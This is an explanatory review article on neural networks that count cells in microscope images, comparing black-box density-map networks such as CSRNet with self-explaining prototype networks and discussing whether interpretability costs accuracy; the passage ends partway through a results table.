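# Accuracy and interpretability in image counting: can self-explaining models match black-box networks?

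## What is a counting network, and when does it explain itself?

A counting network is a neural network that takes an image and returns the number of objects in it, such as cells under a microscope, colonies on a dish, or leaves on a plant. Pathologists and biologists have long made such counts by eye. They base decisions on these counts, so it matters how accurate a network's count is and whether anyone can check where it came from.

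Pathologists grade a breast tumour partly by counting its mitoses, the cells caught in the middle of dividing. Under the Nottingham grading system, 0 to 7 mitoses in ten high-power microscope fields score 1, 8 to 15 score 2, and 16 or more score 3, according to *Accuracy and efficiency of an artificial intelligence tool when counting breast mitoses*. This score and two others, for the shape of the nuclei and the formation of tubules, determine the grade, which guides treatment. Patients with grade 3 tumours are often candidates for chemotherapy and patients with grade 1 tumours for less toxic hormonal therapy, as *Assessment of tumour proliferation by use of the mitotic activity index* notes. If the true count is 16, missing one cell lowers the score from 3 to 2, and also lowers the grade if the other two scores put the tumour near a boundary. Human counters make this kind of mistake too.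 Veta, van Diest and colleagues (2016), in *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer*, call the task tedious, subjective and poorly reproducible, particularly among non-experts.

Eye banks count the cells that line the back of a donated cornea. They need a healthy lining with more than 2,000 cells per square millimetre for the graft to last as long as possible, according to *Factors Affecting the Density of Corneal Endothelial Cells Cultured from Donor Corneas*. Overestimating the density can put a weak cornea into a patient, and underestimating it wastes tissue that is in short supply worldwide. *Overestimation of corneal endothelial cell density by automated method in glaucomatous eyes* reports estimates that were too high in patients whose lining was already damaged.

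In research, a wrong count can misdirect an experiment. *IDCIA* (Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues, 2024) describes work at Iowa State University in which biologists stimulate stem cells electrically and then count them to help choose the voltage and duration of the stimulation. The experts there accept a count that is off by at most 5%.

### From dots to a density map

A program can count objects by finding each one, but this breaks down when they overlap. It can also learn to predict the total directly from the whole image. That works better in crowded images but needs many labelled examples, because a total doesn't show where the objects are. In *Learning To Count Objects in Images*, Lempitsky and Zisserman (2010) proposed an approach between these two, density map estimation, which most counting networks still use.

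A person puts one dot on each object in each training image. A program then replaces every dot with a Gaussian, a small bell-shaped bump that spreads over the neighbouring pixels and has values that add up to 1. Where bumps overlap, the program adds them. The result is a density map, an image-sized grid of numbers whose sum over any region is the number of objects in that region. A network learns to predict these maps from the images alone, and its count for a new image is the sum of the predicted map.

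The arithmetic is easy to do by hand. Take an image of four rows and five columns, with one object at row 2, column 2 and another at row 3, column 4. For the bump, use a three-by-three pattern with 4 in the middle, 2 on each side and 1 in each corner, all divided by 16 so that the bump sums to 1. Adding the two bumps gives this map, in sixteenths:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
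| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The rows sum to 4, 12, 12 and 4, for a total of 32 sixteenths, or 2 objects. The three left-hand columns hold 20 sixteenths, or 1.25 objects, which is all of the left object plus the quarter of the right object's bump that falls in column 3. Fractions like this are normal. An object at the edge of an image also loses whatever part of its bump falls outside. Lempitsky and Zisserman consider this desirable, because a cell that the frame cuts in half should not count as a whole one. In one of their test images, two rectangles that held 6 and 10 cells had counts of 6.52 and 9.37.

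Marking each object with a dot takes an annotator little more effort than recording a total, since people tend to count by pointing anyway. Dots help most when labelled images are scarce. On synthetic pictures of about 171 bacterial cells each, with only two images for training and two for tuning, the density method was off by 6.3 cells on average, the best detector by 20.1 and the best direct rule by 37.7. With 32 images for each purpose, the gap nearly closed, and the errors were 3.5, 4.9 and 5.2 cells respectively.

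The 2010 method used a codebook of local textures rather than a deep network. It assigned each pixel to one entry, gave each entry a learned weight, and summed the weights across pixels. In principle, a person could have read off how much each texture added to the count.

### CSRNet

Deep networks replaced the codebook, and CSRNet is the one that recurs in work on explainable counting. Li, Zhang and Chen (2018) designed it for photographs of dense crowds. Its front end is the first ten convolutional layers of VGG-16, an existing image-classification network. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each one responds. Three pooling steps in the front end each halve the height and width, so the output is one eighth of the input size on each side. An 800 by 600 pixel image becomes a grid of 100 by 75 locations.

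Further pooling would let each location draw on more of the image, but the map would become too coarse to be useful. The back end therefore uses dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the nine weights of a three-by-three filter. At a dilation rate of 2, the filter spans five by five positions with no extra weights and no loss of resolution. Li and colleagues compared rates on one crowd dataset and found that a rate of 2 gave the lowest average error, 68.2 people per image, compared with 69.7 without dilation and 75.8 at a rate of 4.

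After six such layers, each location has a feature vector of 64 numbers, and a final layer weights and combines these into a single density value. The layers that turn an image into a grid of feature vectors are called a network's backbone, and the step that turns the features into the predicted density is called the readout.

For the target maps, Li and colleagues set the width of each Gaussian in the densest scenes to 0.3 times the average distance to the nearest neighbouring heads, and they use a fixed width for sparser datasets. Training then reduces the squared difference between the predicted and target maps at each location. The training objective does not include the total count, which is computed only after the map is finished.

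### Measuring the error

The usual score for a counting network is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between the predicted and true counts across the test images. Suppose three images hold 30, 60 and 150 cells and a network returns 36, 57 and 147. The errors are +6, −3 and −3. Their plain average is zero, which would make the network look perfect, but the MAE is (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 4 cells.

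Errors of opposite sign can cancel within one image. A network that misses five cells and counts five specks of dust has an error of zero. A stricter measure divides the image into a grid and adds up the absolute errors of the pieces. When Li and colleagues applied it to CSRNet on images of road traffic, the average error rose from 3.56 vehicles for whole images to 15.04 for images cut into 64 pieces. Some of that rise comes from vehicles that straddle a cut, where a small shift in the map moves weight from one piece to the next. Even so, a network can get the total nearly right while locating the objects fairly poorly.

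MAE also doesn't account for the size of an error relative to the true count. In the example above, an error of 6 in an image of 30 cells is 20%, while 3 in 150 is 2%. Mohammed and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the share of images on which the error is within the 5% that their experts accept. The two scores can rank networks differently. Of the five networks they trained on their cell images, Count-ception had the lowest MAE (15.47) but met the 5% limit on only 9% of the images. CSRNet had an MAE of 18.64 and met the limit on 17%, while MCNN had an MAE of 19.57 and never met it. They concluded that none of the five could replace manual counting.

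### Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and self-explaining models

CSRNet is a black-box model, which means a person cannot follow its computation from input to output. People can look at the density map it produces, but they cannot trace how its roughly 16 million parameters turned a patch of pixels into a density of, say, 0.2.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. Some procedures trace the output back through the network to the pixels that influenced it most. Others alter parts of the image and record how the output changes. The result is often a heatmap laid over the image. Many of these procedures conveniently work on any trained model, but Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to them in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*: the explanation may not match what the model computed, and it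 may be too limited to account for the model's behaviour. Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what determined the output.

In a self-explaining model, the explanation is a step in the computation that produces the output. A self-explaining counter therefore cannot produce a count without its explanation, whereas removing a post-hoc heatmap leaves the count unchanged. Decision trees and short lists of rules have always been self-explaining. It is harder to make a deep network self-explaining without losing the accuracy that people use deep networks for.

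### The prototype layer

The self-explaining layer in CountXplain, the first network to use one for density map estimation, comes from ProtoPNet. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* to identify bird species. They describe its accuracy as comparable with that of the same kind of network without the explanation. Between the backbone and the readout, ProtoPNet has a prototype layer that compares parts of a picture with parts of pictures from the training set.

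The backbone delivers a grid of feature vectors, seven by seven for the bird photographs. A prototype is one more vector of the same length, which the network learns in training and which stands for a visual pattern. At each location the layer computes the squared distance *d* between the feature vector there and the prototype, by subtracting number from number, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts the distance into a similarity,

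log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + *e*)),

where *e* is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. With *e* at 0.0001 (and natural logarithms), a distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, a distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.69 and a distance of 10 gives 0.10. Only close matches count for much. The scores of one prototype at all locations form its similarity map, which a program can enlarge to the size of the image and display as a heatmap.

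A prototype is at first only a list of numbers, which a person cannot look at as an image. At intervals during training, a step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector that the backbone produces from any patch of the training images (in ProtoPNet, from images of the same species). The prototype is then the exact vector of a real patch, and that patch serves as its picture.

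Moving the prototypes changes the output. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, projection can lower the score of the correct species by only a limited amount if each prototype moves only a short way. The classifier's answer stays correct as long as that species still has the highest score. But a count is a sum over thousands of locations, so small shifts in the same direction add up.

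The readout is linear, meaning that it multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the products. ProtoPNet first reduces each similarity map to its highest value, because the position of the bird's head in the photograph doesn't matter. For one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the highest value was 3.954 for a head prototype of that species and only 1.447 for a head prototype of Brewer's sparrow. Keeping only the highest value is useless for counting, because it would be much the same for one cell as for two hundred. *CountXplain* (Mohammed, Tavanapong and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the whole similarity maps and applies the linear readout at every location, which yields a density map.

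This example calculates the density at one location, using vectors of two numbers instead of the usual dozens. The feature vector is (0.2, 0.9). A prototype for cells is (0.3, 0.7), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and a prototype for background is (0.8, 0.1), at a squared distance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The similarities are 3.04 and 0.69. With learned readout weights of 0.1 for the cell prototype and −0.1 for the background prototype, the density is 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23. Anyone can redo the sum and see that resemblance to a particular training patch added 0.30 of a cell to the count.

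The backbone, which runs before this layer, is as opaque as it was in CSRNet, and nobody can redo its computation by hand. Nothing in the layer explains why the backbone turned these pixels into (0.2, 0.9), so "self-explaining" describes only the last few steps of such a network.

### The benchmark images

The experiments repeatedly use five collections of cell images. The figure after ± is the standard deviation, which measures how much the number of cells varies from image to image.

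| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Image type | Cells per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCC | 176 | 306 × 322 to 798 × 788 | Brightfield, several cell types | 34 ± 22 |
| IDCIA (DAPI part) | 119 | 800 × 600 | Fluorescence, stained nuclei of rat stem cells | 141 ± 120 |
| MBM | 44 | 600 × 600 | Stained human bone marrow | 126 ± 33 |
| ADI | 200 | 150 × 150 | Human fat tissue from histology slides | 165 ± 44 |
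| VGG cells | 200 | 256 × 256 | Synthetic fluorescence, bacteria | 174 ± 64 |

The Dublin Cell Counting dataset (DCC) comes from *People, Penguins and Petri Dishes* (2017), which gives its size as 177 images, though Mohammed and colleagues report 176 in CountXplain. It includes mouse stem cells, human lung cancer cells and human white blood cells at two magnifications, and some images contain no cells. *DLA-Count* (2025) gives the range of image sizes. IDCIA has 262 images under seven different stains, but the work on explainable counting uses only those stained with DAPI, a dye that marks every nucleus. These are the most crowded images in the collection, and their cell counts vary by almost as much as the average count.

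The figures for MBM, ADI and the VGG cells come from *Count-ception* (Cohen, Boucher and colleagues, 2017). Fat cells are hard to count because they are packed together with almost no gaps and vary greatly in size. The VGG cells are the computer-generated bacteria from the 2010 paper. *MicroscopyMatching* (2026) still used all of these except IDCIA as benchmarks.

These collections are small. CountXplain trains on 100 of the 119 DAPI images and tests on the other 19, so an error of 19 cells on one image adds one cell to the MAE. The DCC test set has 76 images.

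The true counts are also open to dispute. Experts who annotated the same real images disagreed so widely that Lempitsky and Zisserman thought a fair comparison of methods was impossible, so they used synthetic images. Cohen and colleagues, with help from domain experts, had to add nuclei that the original annotation of the bone marrow images had left out. One molecular biologist placed the dots in DCC, and a group of undergraduates supervised by an experienced graduate student placed those in IDCIA. When two networks differ by a fraction of a cell on these images, that difference may well be smaller than the difference between two careful people annotating the same image.

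## Does interpretability cost accuracy in general?

The usual case for a trade-off rests on a fact about sets. Take all the models a developer could train for a task and call that set *H*. A person can follow some of them; call those *I*. Each model has a true error, meaning its average error on new images from the same source as the training images. The model in *I* with the lowest true error also belongs to *H*, so

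lowest true error in *H* ≤ lowest true error in *I*.

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can be no more accurate than the best model overall. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) build their analysis on this inequality in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They don't define interpretability and assume only that someone can sort models into those that qualify and those that don't, so the inequality holds for any definition. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable, so that choosing an interpretable model means losing accuracy.

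The inequality compares the best model in each set, but training picks the model that does best on a limited sample of images, and that is usually a different one.

### Approximation error and estimation error

The approximation error of a set of models is the lowest true error that any model in the set can reach. The estimation error is the additional error the trained model has because it learned from a finite sample. The trained model's true error is the sum of the two. Constraining the set can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

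Suppose a lab grows cells from two donors and wants to predict how many cells the next well of a culture plate will hold. Wells from donor A hold 100 cells on average and wells from donor B hold 104, and counts in individual wells vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 cells. Two models learn from the counts in *n* wells, half from each donor. The flexible model predicts each donor's average count in those wells, and the restricted model predicts the average of all *n* counts, whichever donor the next well comes from.

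In squared error, the flexible model has an approximation error of 100, which is the scatter that neither model can predict. Its estimation error is 200/*n*, because it computes each of its two averages from only half the wells. The restricted model's best prediction is 102 for everyone. This is off by 2 cells for each donor, so its approximation error is 100 + 2² = 104. But its estimation error is only 100/*n*, because it computes its single average from all the wells.

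| Wells counted | Flexible model | Restricted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 + 20 = 120 | 104 + 10 = 114 |
| 20 | 100 + 10 = 110 | 104 + 5 = 109 |
| 50 | 100 + 4 = 104 | 104 + 2 = 106 |
| 100 | 100 + 2 = 102 | 104 + 1 = 105 |

The two models are equally accurate at 25 wells. The restricted model is more accurate with fewer wells, even though it is wrong about both donors, and the flexible model is more accurate with any larger number.

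Dziugaite and colleagues reach the same conclusion for binary classification, where a model answers yes or no. Up to constants, their bound on the estimation error is the square root of capacity/*m*, where *m* is the number of training examples and capacity is roughly how many different patterns of answers the models in the set can produce. When examples far outnumber capacity, the estimation error is small with or without the constraint, so any rise in approximation error lowers accuracy. When examples are scarcer, the constraint may reduce estimation error by as much as it raises approximation error, or more. Almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can therefore occur, which may be why published reports conflict. In healthcare, for example, Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that developers must trade accuracy against interpretability, while Heo and colleagues reported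 in 2018 that their interpretable classifiers did as well as uninterpretable ones on several medical tasks.

But a smaller set doesn't always have a smaller estimation error. If the large set contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable set does not, the bound for the large set can shrink like capacity/*m* instead of √(capacity/*m*). With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, that gives 0.01. An interpretable set with a capacity of 25, still at the slower square-root rate, gives √(25/10,000) = 0.05.

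In other cases, a good interpretable model may exist but nobody can find it. Dziugaite and colleagues consider rules of the form "A and B, or C and D, or E and F", where each letter is a yes-or-no condition. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules in this form. The same rule can be multiplied out into a list of eight clauses that must all hold, such as "A or C or E". With ten conditions in each of the three groups, the list has 1,000 clauses. An efficient algorithm can learn rules in this longer form, given more examples, but a person can hardly read the result. Here, requiring the interpretable form adds no approximation error and only makes a good rule harder to find.

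Strictly speaking, this analysis does not cover prototype networks. It assumes that which models count as interpretable does not depend on the training data, but projection allows only prototypes that come from patches of the training images. Dziugaite and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of ProtoPNet, argues that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In her 2019 article *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she urges developers to use interpretable models instead. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) restate the argument, which covers both practice and benchmarks, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

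In practice, developers train a model, look at its mistakes, fix faults in the data or in the way they measure error, and train again. This is easier with a model they can understand, so an interpretable model may well end up more accurate. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors in them have affected decisions about people's freedom. Yet it seems no more accurate than a decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

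On benchmarks, where the data stay fixed, they find no evidence of a general loss either. They concede that very small models nearly always lose some accuracy, but they don't equate interpretable with small. Their training method minimises the prediction error plus a constant times a penalty for being hard to interpret. They describe the constant as trading accuracy against the penalty, so the method allows for some loss of accuracy. But they reject the assumption that a developer has to accept a loss before even trying.

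This is a good reason to try an interpretable model first. It is a weaker guide to any particular task, because there could be a large trade-off in counting cells even if there is none in general. The claimed gain in practice is also hard to test, since benchmarks exclude by design the rounds of repair that are supposed to produce it.

### The Rashomon set

Why would an accurate interpretable model exist at all? One answer is that a task often has a great many accurate models, so that some of them are probably interpretable. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models *F* as

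{ *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* },

where *L*(*f*) is the average error of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest such error, and *θ* is a tolerance that the developer chooses. If the best counting network in the class has a training error of 3.0 cells and *θ* is 0.2, the set contains every network in the class with an error of up to 3.2. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in the set.

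In one of their worked cases, a class holds 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best, this time by true error. A simpler class consists of 526 models drawn from it at random. The chance that the simpler class contains no good model is about 0.99 to the power 526, or half a percent. If only 0.1% of the models are good, the simpler class needs 5,156 models to keep that chance as low.

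The conclusion depends mostly on the random draw, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr call the example artificial. Interpretable models aren't chosen at random, and requiring interpretability could exclude exactly the region where the good models lie. Another of their results doesn't need the draw, but it assumes, among other things, that every complex model has a simple one close to it. For a deep network on images, whether that assumption holds is much of what we want to find out.

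They also suggest checking whether several standard methods reach about the same error on a dataset. If so, its Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more promising. The five counting networks that Mohammed and colleagues trained on their cell images had errors several cells apart, so by this check a search there looks less promising.

### Label noise

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon ratios are often large because labels are noisy. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, so the variance of its error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Flipping 20% of the labels at random raises its measured error to 26% and the variance to 0.19. Higher variance makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data. A careful developer notices this in validation and switches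 to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is close to the best.

Their experiments support several of these steps. The decision trees selected by cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, became shallower as noise increased. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio or a closely related measure fell as models became more complex. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets while keeping the class of trees fixed, the number of trees in the Rashomon set rose on average.

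Part of that growth may come from label noise making real differences in accuracy look smaller. Suppose two classifiers have true errors of 10% and 14%. After 20% of the labels flip, their expected measured errors are 26% and 28.4%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. With a tolerance of 3 points, the worse classifier now enters the set, although its true error hasn't changed. Noise can thus make an interpretable model look as accurate as a black box when it is actually less accurate. This matters for cell images, where even experts disagree about the true count.

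### Image classifiers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from tables. Each column in a table, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes, means something by itself, while a single pixel in an image means very little. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on images, but maintain that interpretable neural networks can match black-box ones there too.

Rudin and colleagues use "interpretable" differently for tables and images. For a table, they prefer a model whose whole calculation a person can understand. For an image, they accept a network that shows some of its intermediate steps. The standard for images is easier to meet without losing accuracy, because an opaque backbone still does most of the computation. The theory about simple models therefore lends little support to the claim that interpretable image networks can match black-box accuracy, which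 needs separate evidence.

Chen and colleagues trained six backbones with and without ProtoPNet's prototype layer on the same cropped photographs of 200 bird species. The figures are the percentages of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | With prototypes | Without | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
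| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

This comparison is fair because each pair shares a backbone and training images. Chen and colleagues call the results comparable, which is generous. The prototype layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average, helping only the two weakest backbones and hurting the other four. The best network with prototypes reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 82.3% for the best without them. Except for DenseNet-121, the gaps are much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points. The largest loss amounts to about 200 more misidentified birds among roughly 5,900 test images.

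The gains for the VGG backbones don't contradict the inequality about sets, because ProtoPNet adds layers to its backbone and so isn't a restricted version of the baseline. The extra layers may account for part of the gains.

Chen and colleagues recover the lost accuracy by adding up the scores of several ProtoPNets. Three of them together reach 84.8% on cropped images of birds, close to the 85.4% of the best network they list for cropped images. This comparison no longer has a matched baseline. The other published networks have different architectures, and some used extra annotation of the birds' parts, but none is a sum of three ordinary networks, which would probably also have been more accurate than a single one. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets together reach 80.8%, against 86.5% for the best of the other networks.

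In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) retrained ProtoPNet and two successors, ProtoPool and PIPNet, on the same ResNet-50 backbone. ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, which cuts the number of prototypes from 2,000 to 205 on the bird photographs. PIPNet has no separate prototype vectors. It pushes each image location towards one of a fixed list of learned patterns, and its readout can only add evidence for a species. PIPNet was the most accurate on both birds and car models. It classified 74.0% of the birds correctly, against 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool, and 85.8% of the cars, against 82.6% for ProtoPNet and 83.3% for ProtoPool.

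The network with the strictest readout was also the most accurate, which is some evidence that a well-chosen constraint doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the evaluation has no black-box baseline on the same ResNet-50, so it can't show how much accuracy, if any, the three networks lost by being interpretable. Schlinge and colleagues consider matching black-box accuracy an unsolved problem for truly interpretable models.

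The results from Schlinge and colleagues also show how much accuracy depends on the training setup. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10% lower on birds and cars than in the original reports, most likely, they think, because they halved the length of the feature vectors. PIPNet scored 8% below its original results, mainly because they gave it a grid of 7 by 7 locations instead of 28 by 28. These shifts are larger than any difference in the ProtoPNet table. A gap of two or three points between two networks could therefore come from the prototype layer or from more careful tuning of one of them.

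### From classes to counts

The inequality about sets and the split into approximation and estimation error hold for counts as well as for classes. Most of the finer results carry over less easily. Dziugaite and colleagues prove their bounds for yes-or-no labels, and the noise experiments also use such labels. The 2019 study of Rashomon sets by Semenova and colleagues includes 14 regression problems, in which the model predicts a number, but all use tabular data. In their 2023 work, they prove that noise raises the Rashomon ratio for one kind of linear regression, but the noise is in the inputs, not the labels. They also warn that when an error measure grows with the size of the mistake, a single outlier can largely determine which models belong to the set. In counting, one very crowded image could have this effect.

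Classification also tolerates small errors better than counting does, because shifts too small to change a bird classifier's answer can add up in a count. If a prototype layer raised the density by just 0.0001 at each of the 7,500 locations in CSRNet's map of an 800 by 600 pixel image, the count would rise by 0.75 cells. A loss of 3.5 percentage points on birds can't be converted into a number of cells, and making a counter interpretable could reduce its accuracy even if doing the same to a classifier didn't.

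CountXplain also trains on far fewer images than ProtoPNet, with 100 from IDCIA compared with nearly 6,000 bird photographs before augmentation. With so few images, a constraint is more likely to lower the estimation error by more than it raises the approximation error. But each image provides target densities at thousands of locations, and a backbone already trained on other photographs needs fewer new examples. A developer therefore can't tell from the number of images alone whether a constraint would make a counting network more or less accurate.

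## Does a density map already explain the count?

A density map shows where a count comes from, but not why the network counted something there. It gives a user more to check than a single number, which they can only accept or recount, but less than a set of detected objects, which they can go through one by one.

| Output | What a user can check | What stays hidden | Labels for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
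| Single number | The total, by recounting the whole image | Which objects the network counted | One total per image |
| Density map | The total in any region | Which objects it counted in a crowd, and why a location received its density | A dot on each object |
| Detected or segmented objects | Every object | Why the network accepted or rejected an object | A box or outline around each object |

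The output that is easiest to check has the most trouble with crowded images, as Mohammed, Fonder and colleagues (2025) note in *CellFMCount*.

Because the count is the sum of the map, a density map network is self-explaining in its last step. It can't report 140 cells while displaying a map that adds up to 120. But the individual values in the map remain unexplained. Suppose a clump of cells has a total density of 2.6. The network may have responded weakly to three cells, or it may have responded to two cells and a speck of dust. A user who sees three cells there knows that the total is about right, but can't tell which of these happened. CountXplain's prototype layer is an attempt to show what the network responded to.

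Even the location is only approximate. Each value in CSRNet's map depends on a much wider area of the image than the location it represents, so something nearby can change the density there. Networks that count in small windows limit this effect.

### Counting by segmentation

Morelli, Clissa and colleagues needed to count stained neurons in slices of mouse brain. In their 2021 preprint, *Automatic Cell Counting in Flourescent Microscopy Using Deep Learning*, they call direct regression the natural approach when only the total matters. They rejected it because it does little or nothing to show which items were counted. They chose segmentation instead, in which a network marks the pixels that belong to cells and a program counts the separate regions.

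The journal version, *Automating cell counting in fluorescent microscopy through deep learning with c-ResUnet* (2021), describes the final procedure. The network gives every pixel a probability of belonging to a cell. A program then keeps the pixels above 0.875, removes specks, fills holes and splits regions that look like touching cells. Training penalises errors on the background between cells more heavily when the neighbouring cells are closer and more numerous, so the network learns to keep crowded cells apart. With this weighting, the average error on 70 test images fell from 3.69 to 3.09 cells.

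Morelli and colleagues chose the 0.875 cutoff by how well the network detected individual cells, not by how close its total came to the labelled count, where missed cells and false detections can cancel out. They scored detection with precision, the share of detected objects that are labelled cells, and recall, the share of labelled cells that the network detected. Precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.74, which combine into an F1 score of 0.81.

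These figures mean that for every 100 labelled cells, the network found 74, missed 26 and added about 7 objects that nobody had labelled. Its total was therefore about 81, or 19 too few, although it made about 33 mistakes. Morelli and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that false and missed cells often compensate for each other, so their conclusion that the counts come from accurate detection rather than from errors that cancel is only partly right. Experts who reviewed the mistakes found many of them debatable, and a user can judge them too because each mistake has an outline.

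The preprint reported a much lower error of 0.85 cells, with an F1 score of 0.87, but on a different test set of 60 images and with a cutoff of 0.55. Neither version includes a network that predicts the total directly, so they don't show whether segmentation made the count more or less accurate.

Segmentation tools have improved much since then, and most recent ones build on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network trained on 11 million images. *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation* (Archit and Pape, 2026) compared such tools on 36 microscopy datasets, covering cells and nuclei in four kinds of image. CellPoseSAM, which was trained on 3.34 million annotated cells and nuclei, ranked among the top three for all four kinds. So did the paper's own method, which uses a network's rough predictions to place points on likely cells and then has the same network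 outline a cell around each point. SAM3, the newest general-purpose version, was not yet competitive, and its results depended on the wording of the request. On one set of fluorescent nuclei, it scored 0.509 for "bright spots" and 0.366 for "cell", and it found almost nothing for "nucleus".

These scores measure how well the predicted outlines match the true ones. A slightly misplaced outline lowers the score without changing the count, so the ranking can't be converted into an MAE. Still, a lab can now segment many kinds of cell without drawing outlines for training, which removes one of the main reasons for using a density map instead.

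The same pretrained networks have also improved density maps. Mohammed and colleagues used CellFMCount, a dataset of 3,023 fluorescence images with more than 430,000 dots, to test thirteen methods trained on dots or totals. The best method combines SAM's image encoder with a small density readout. Its MAE was 22.12 cells, compared with 27.46 for the next best, on test images containing 10 to 2,126 cells. None of the thirteen learned from outlines, so the benchmark doesn't show how a tool like CellPoseSAM would do on these images.

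### When cells overlap

To get a list of cells from a density map, a program usually keeps the values above a threshold and treats each connected piece as one cell. This fails when bumps merge. Take a single row of pixels and a bump with the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Two cells with centres three pixels apart give

0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1.

The sum is 2. A threshold of 0.35 leaves two pieces, but a threshold of 0.25 leaves one. If the centres are next to each other, the row becomes

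0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1.

The sum is still 2, but now no threshold gives two pieces. The map has the right count and no longer shows two cells.

Li, Ach and Gerig (2022), in *Improved Counting and Localization from Density Maps for Object Detection*, measured how often this happens and proposed a remedy. Their program looks for a threshold at which each piece holds about one object's worth of density, after allowing for the part of the bump that the threshold cuts off. A piece with 0.5 to 1.5 objects' worth counts as one cell. If a piece holds about two or more, the program fits that many Gaussians to it and takes their centres as the cell positions. The table gives the MAE of each counting method, averaged over ten splits of the data.

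| Dataset | Sum of the map | Thresholded pieces | Fitted objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG cells | 2.05 | 17.18 | 2.94 |
| Synthetic ellipses | 5.02 | 6.48 | 4.68 |
| MBM | 6.56 | 6.02 | 6.23 |
| ADI | 12.72 | 13.90 | 13.45 |
| DCC | 3.12 | 3.17 | 2.83 |

The VGG cells overlap heavily. Nearly every piece above the threshold was a real cell (precision was 99.99%), but recall was only 91.2%, so about 15 of the 176 cells in an average image had merged with a neighbour. Fitting raised recall to 96.6% and reduced the MAE to 2.94 cells, still 0.89 more than the plain sum. On these images, a count that a user can check cell by cell therefore adds roughly that much error.

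On the three real datasets, any loss of accuracy is too small to detect, because the counting methods differ by no more than roughly the variation between data splits. But the locations are less reliable than on the VGG cells. On the ADI fat cells, about 9% of the fitted objects matched no labelled cell, and 11% of the labelled cells had no match.

### A counter separate from the map

A density map network has to locate the cells and get the total right in the same output. In *Rethinking Cell Counting Methods*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that these two tasks conflict, because locating cells requires fine detail while counting benefits from a view of the whole image. They use two separate networks, a counter and a localizer.

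The counter passes the image through the convolutional layers of VGG-19, a deeper relative of CSRNet's front end, and reduces the result to a coarse grid *z* with one number per location. For a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, the grid has 32 by 32 locations. The count is the sum of the absolute values in *z*, and training minimises

| ‖*z*‖₁ − *y* |,

where *y* is the true total. This formula contains no cell positions. High values nevertheless tend to appear where the cells are, so the counter picks up a rough sense of location from totals alone.

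The localizer is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and then restores it to full size. It takes the image and the coarse grid and produces a detailed map of the cells. Its training target is an ordinary density map.

The counter also includes a module for global message passing, which carries information between distant parts of the image. The module uses the feature vector at each location to calculate the positions of a few other places in the image. It then averages the feature vectors at those places and adds the result to the location's own features. Using only a few places takes far less computation than comparing every location with every other.

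Zheng and colleagues compared their method with nine earlier ones on four of the standard datasets. These are the MAEs, in cells:

| Method | DCC | ADI | MBM | VGG cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
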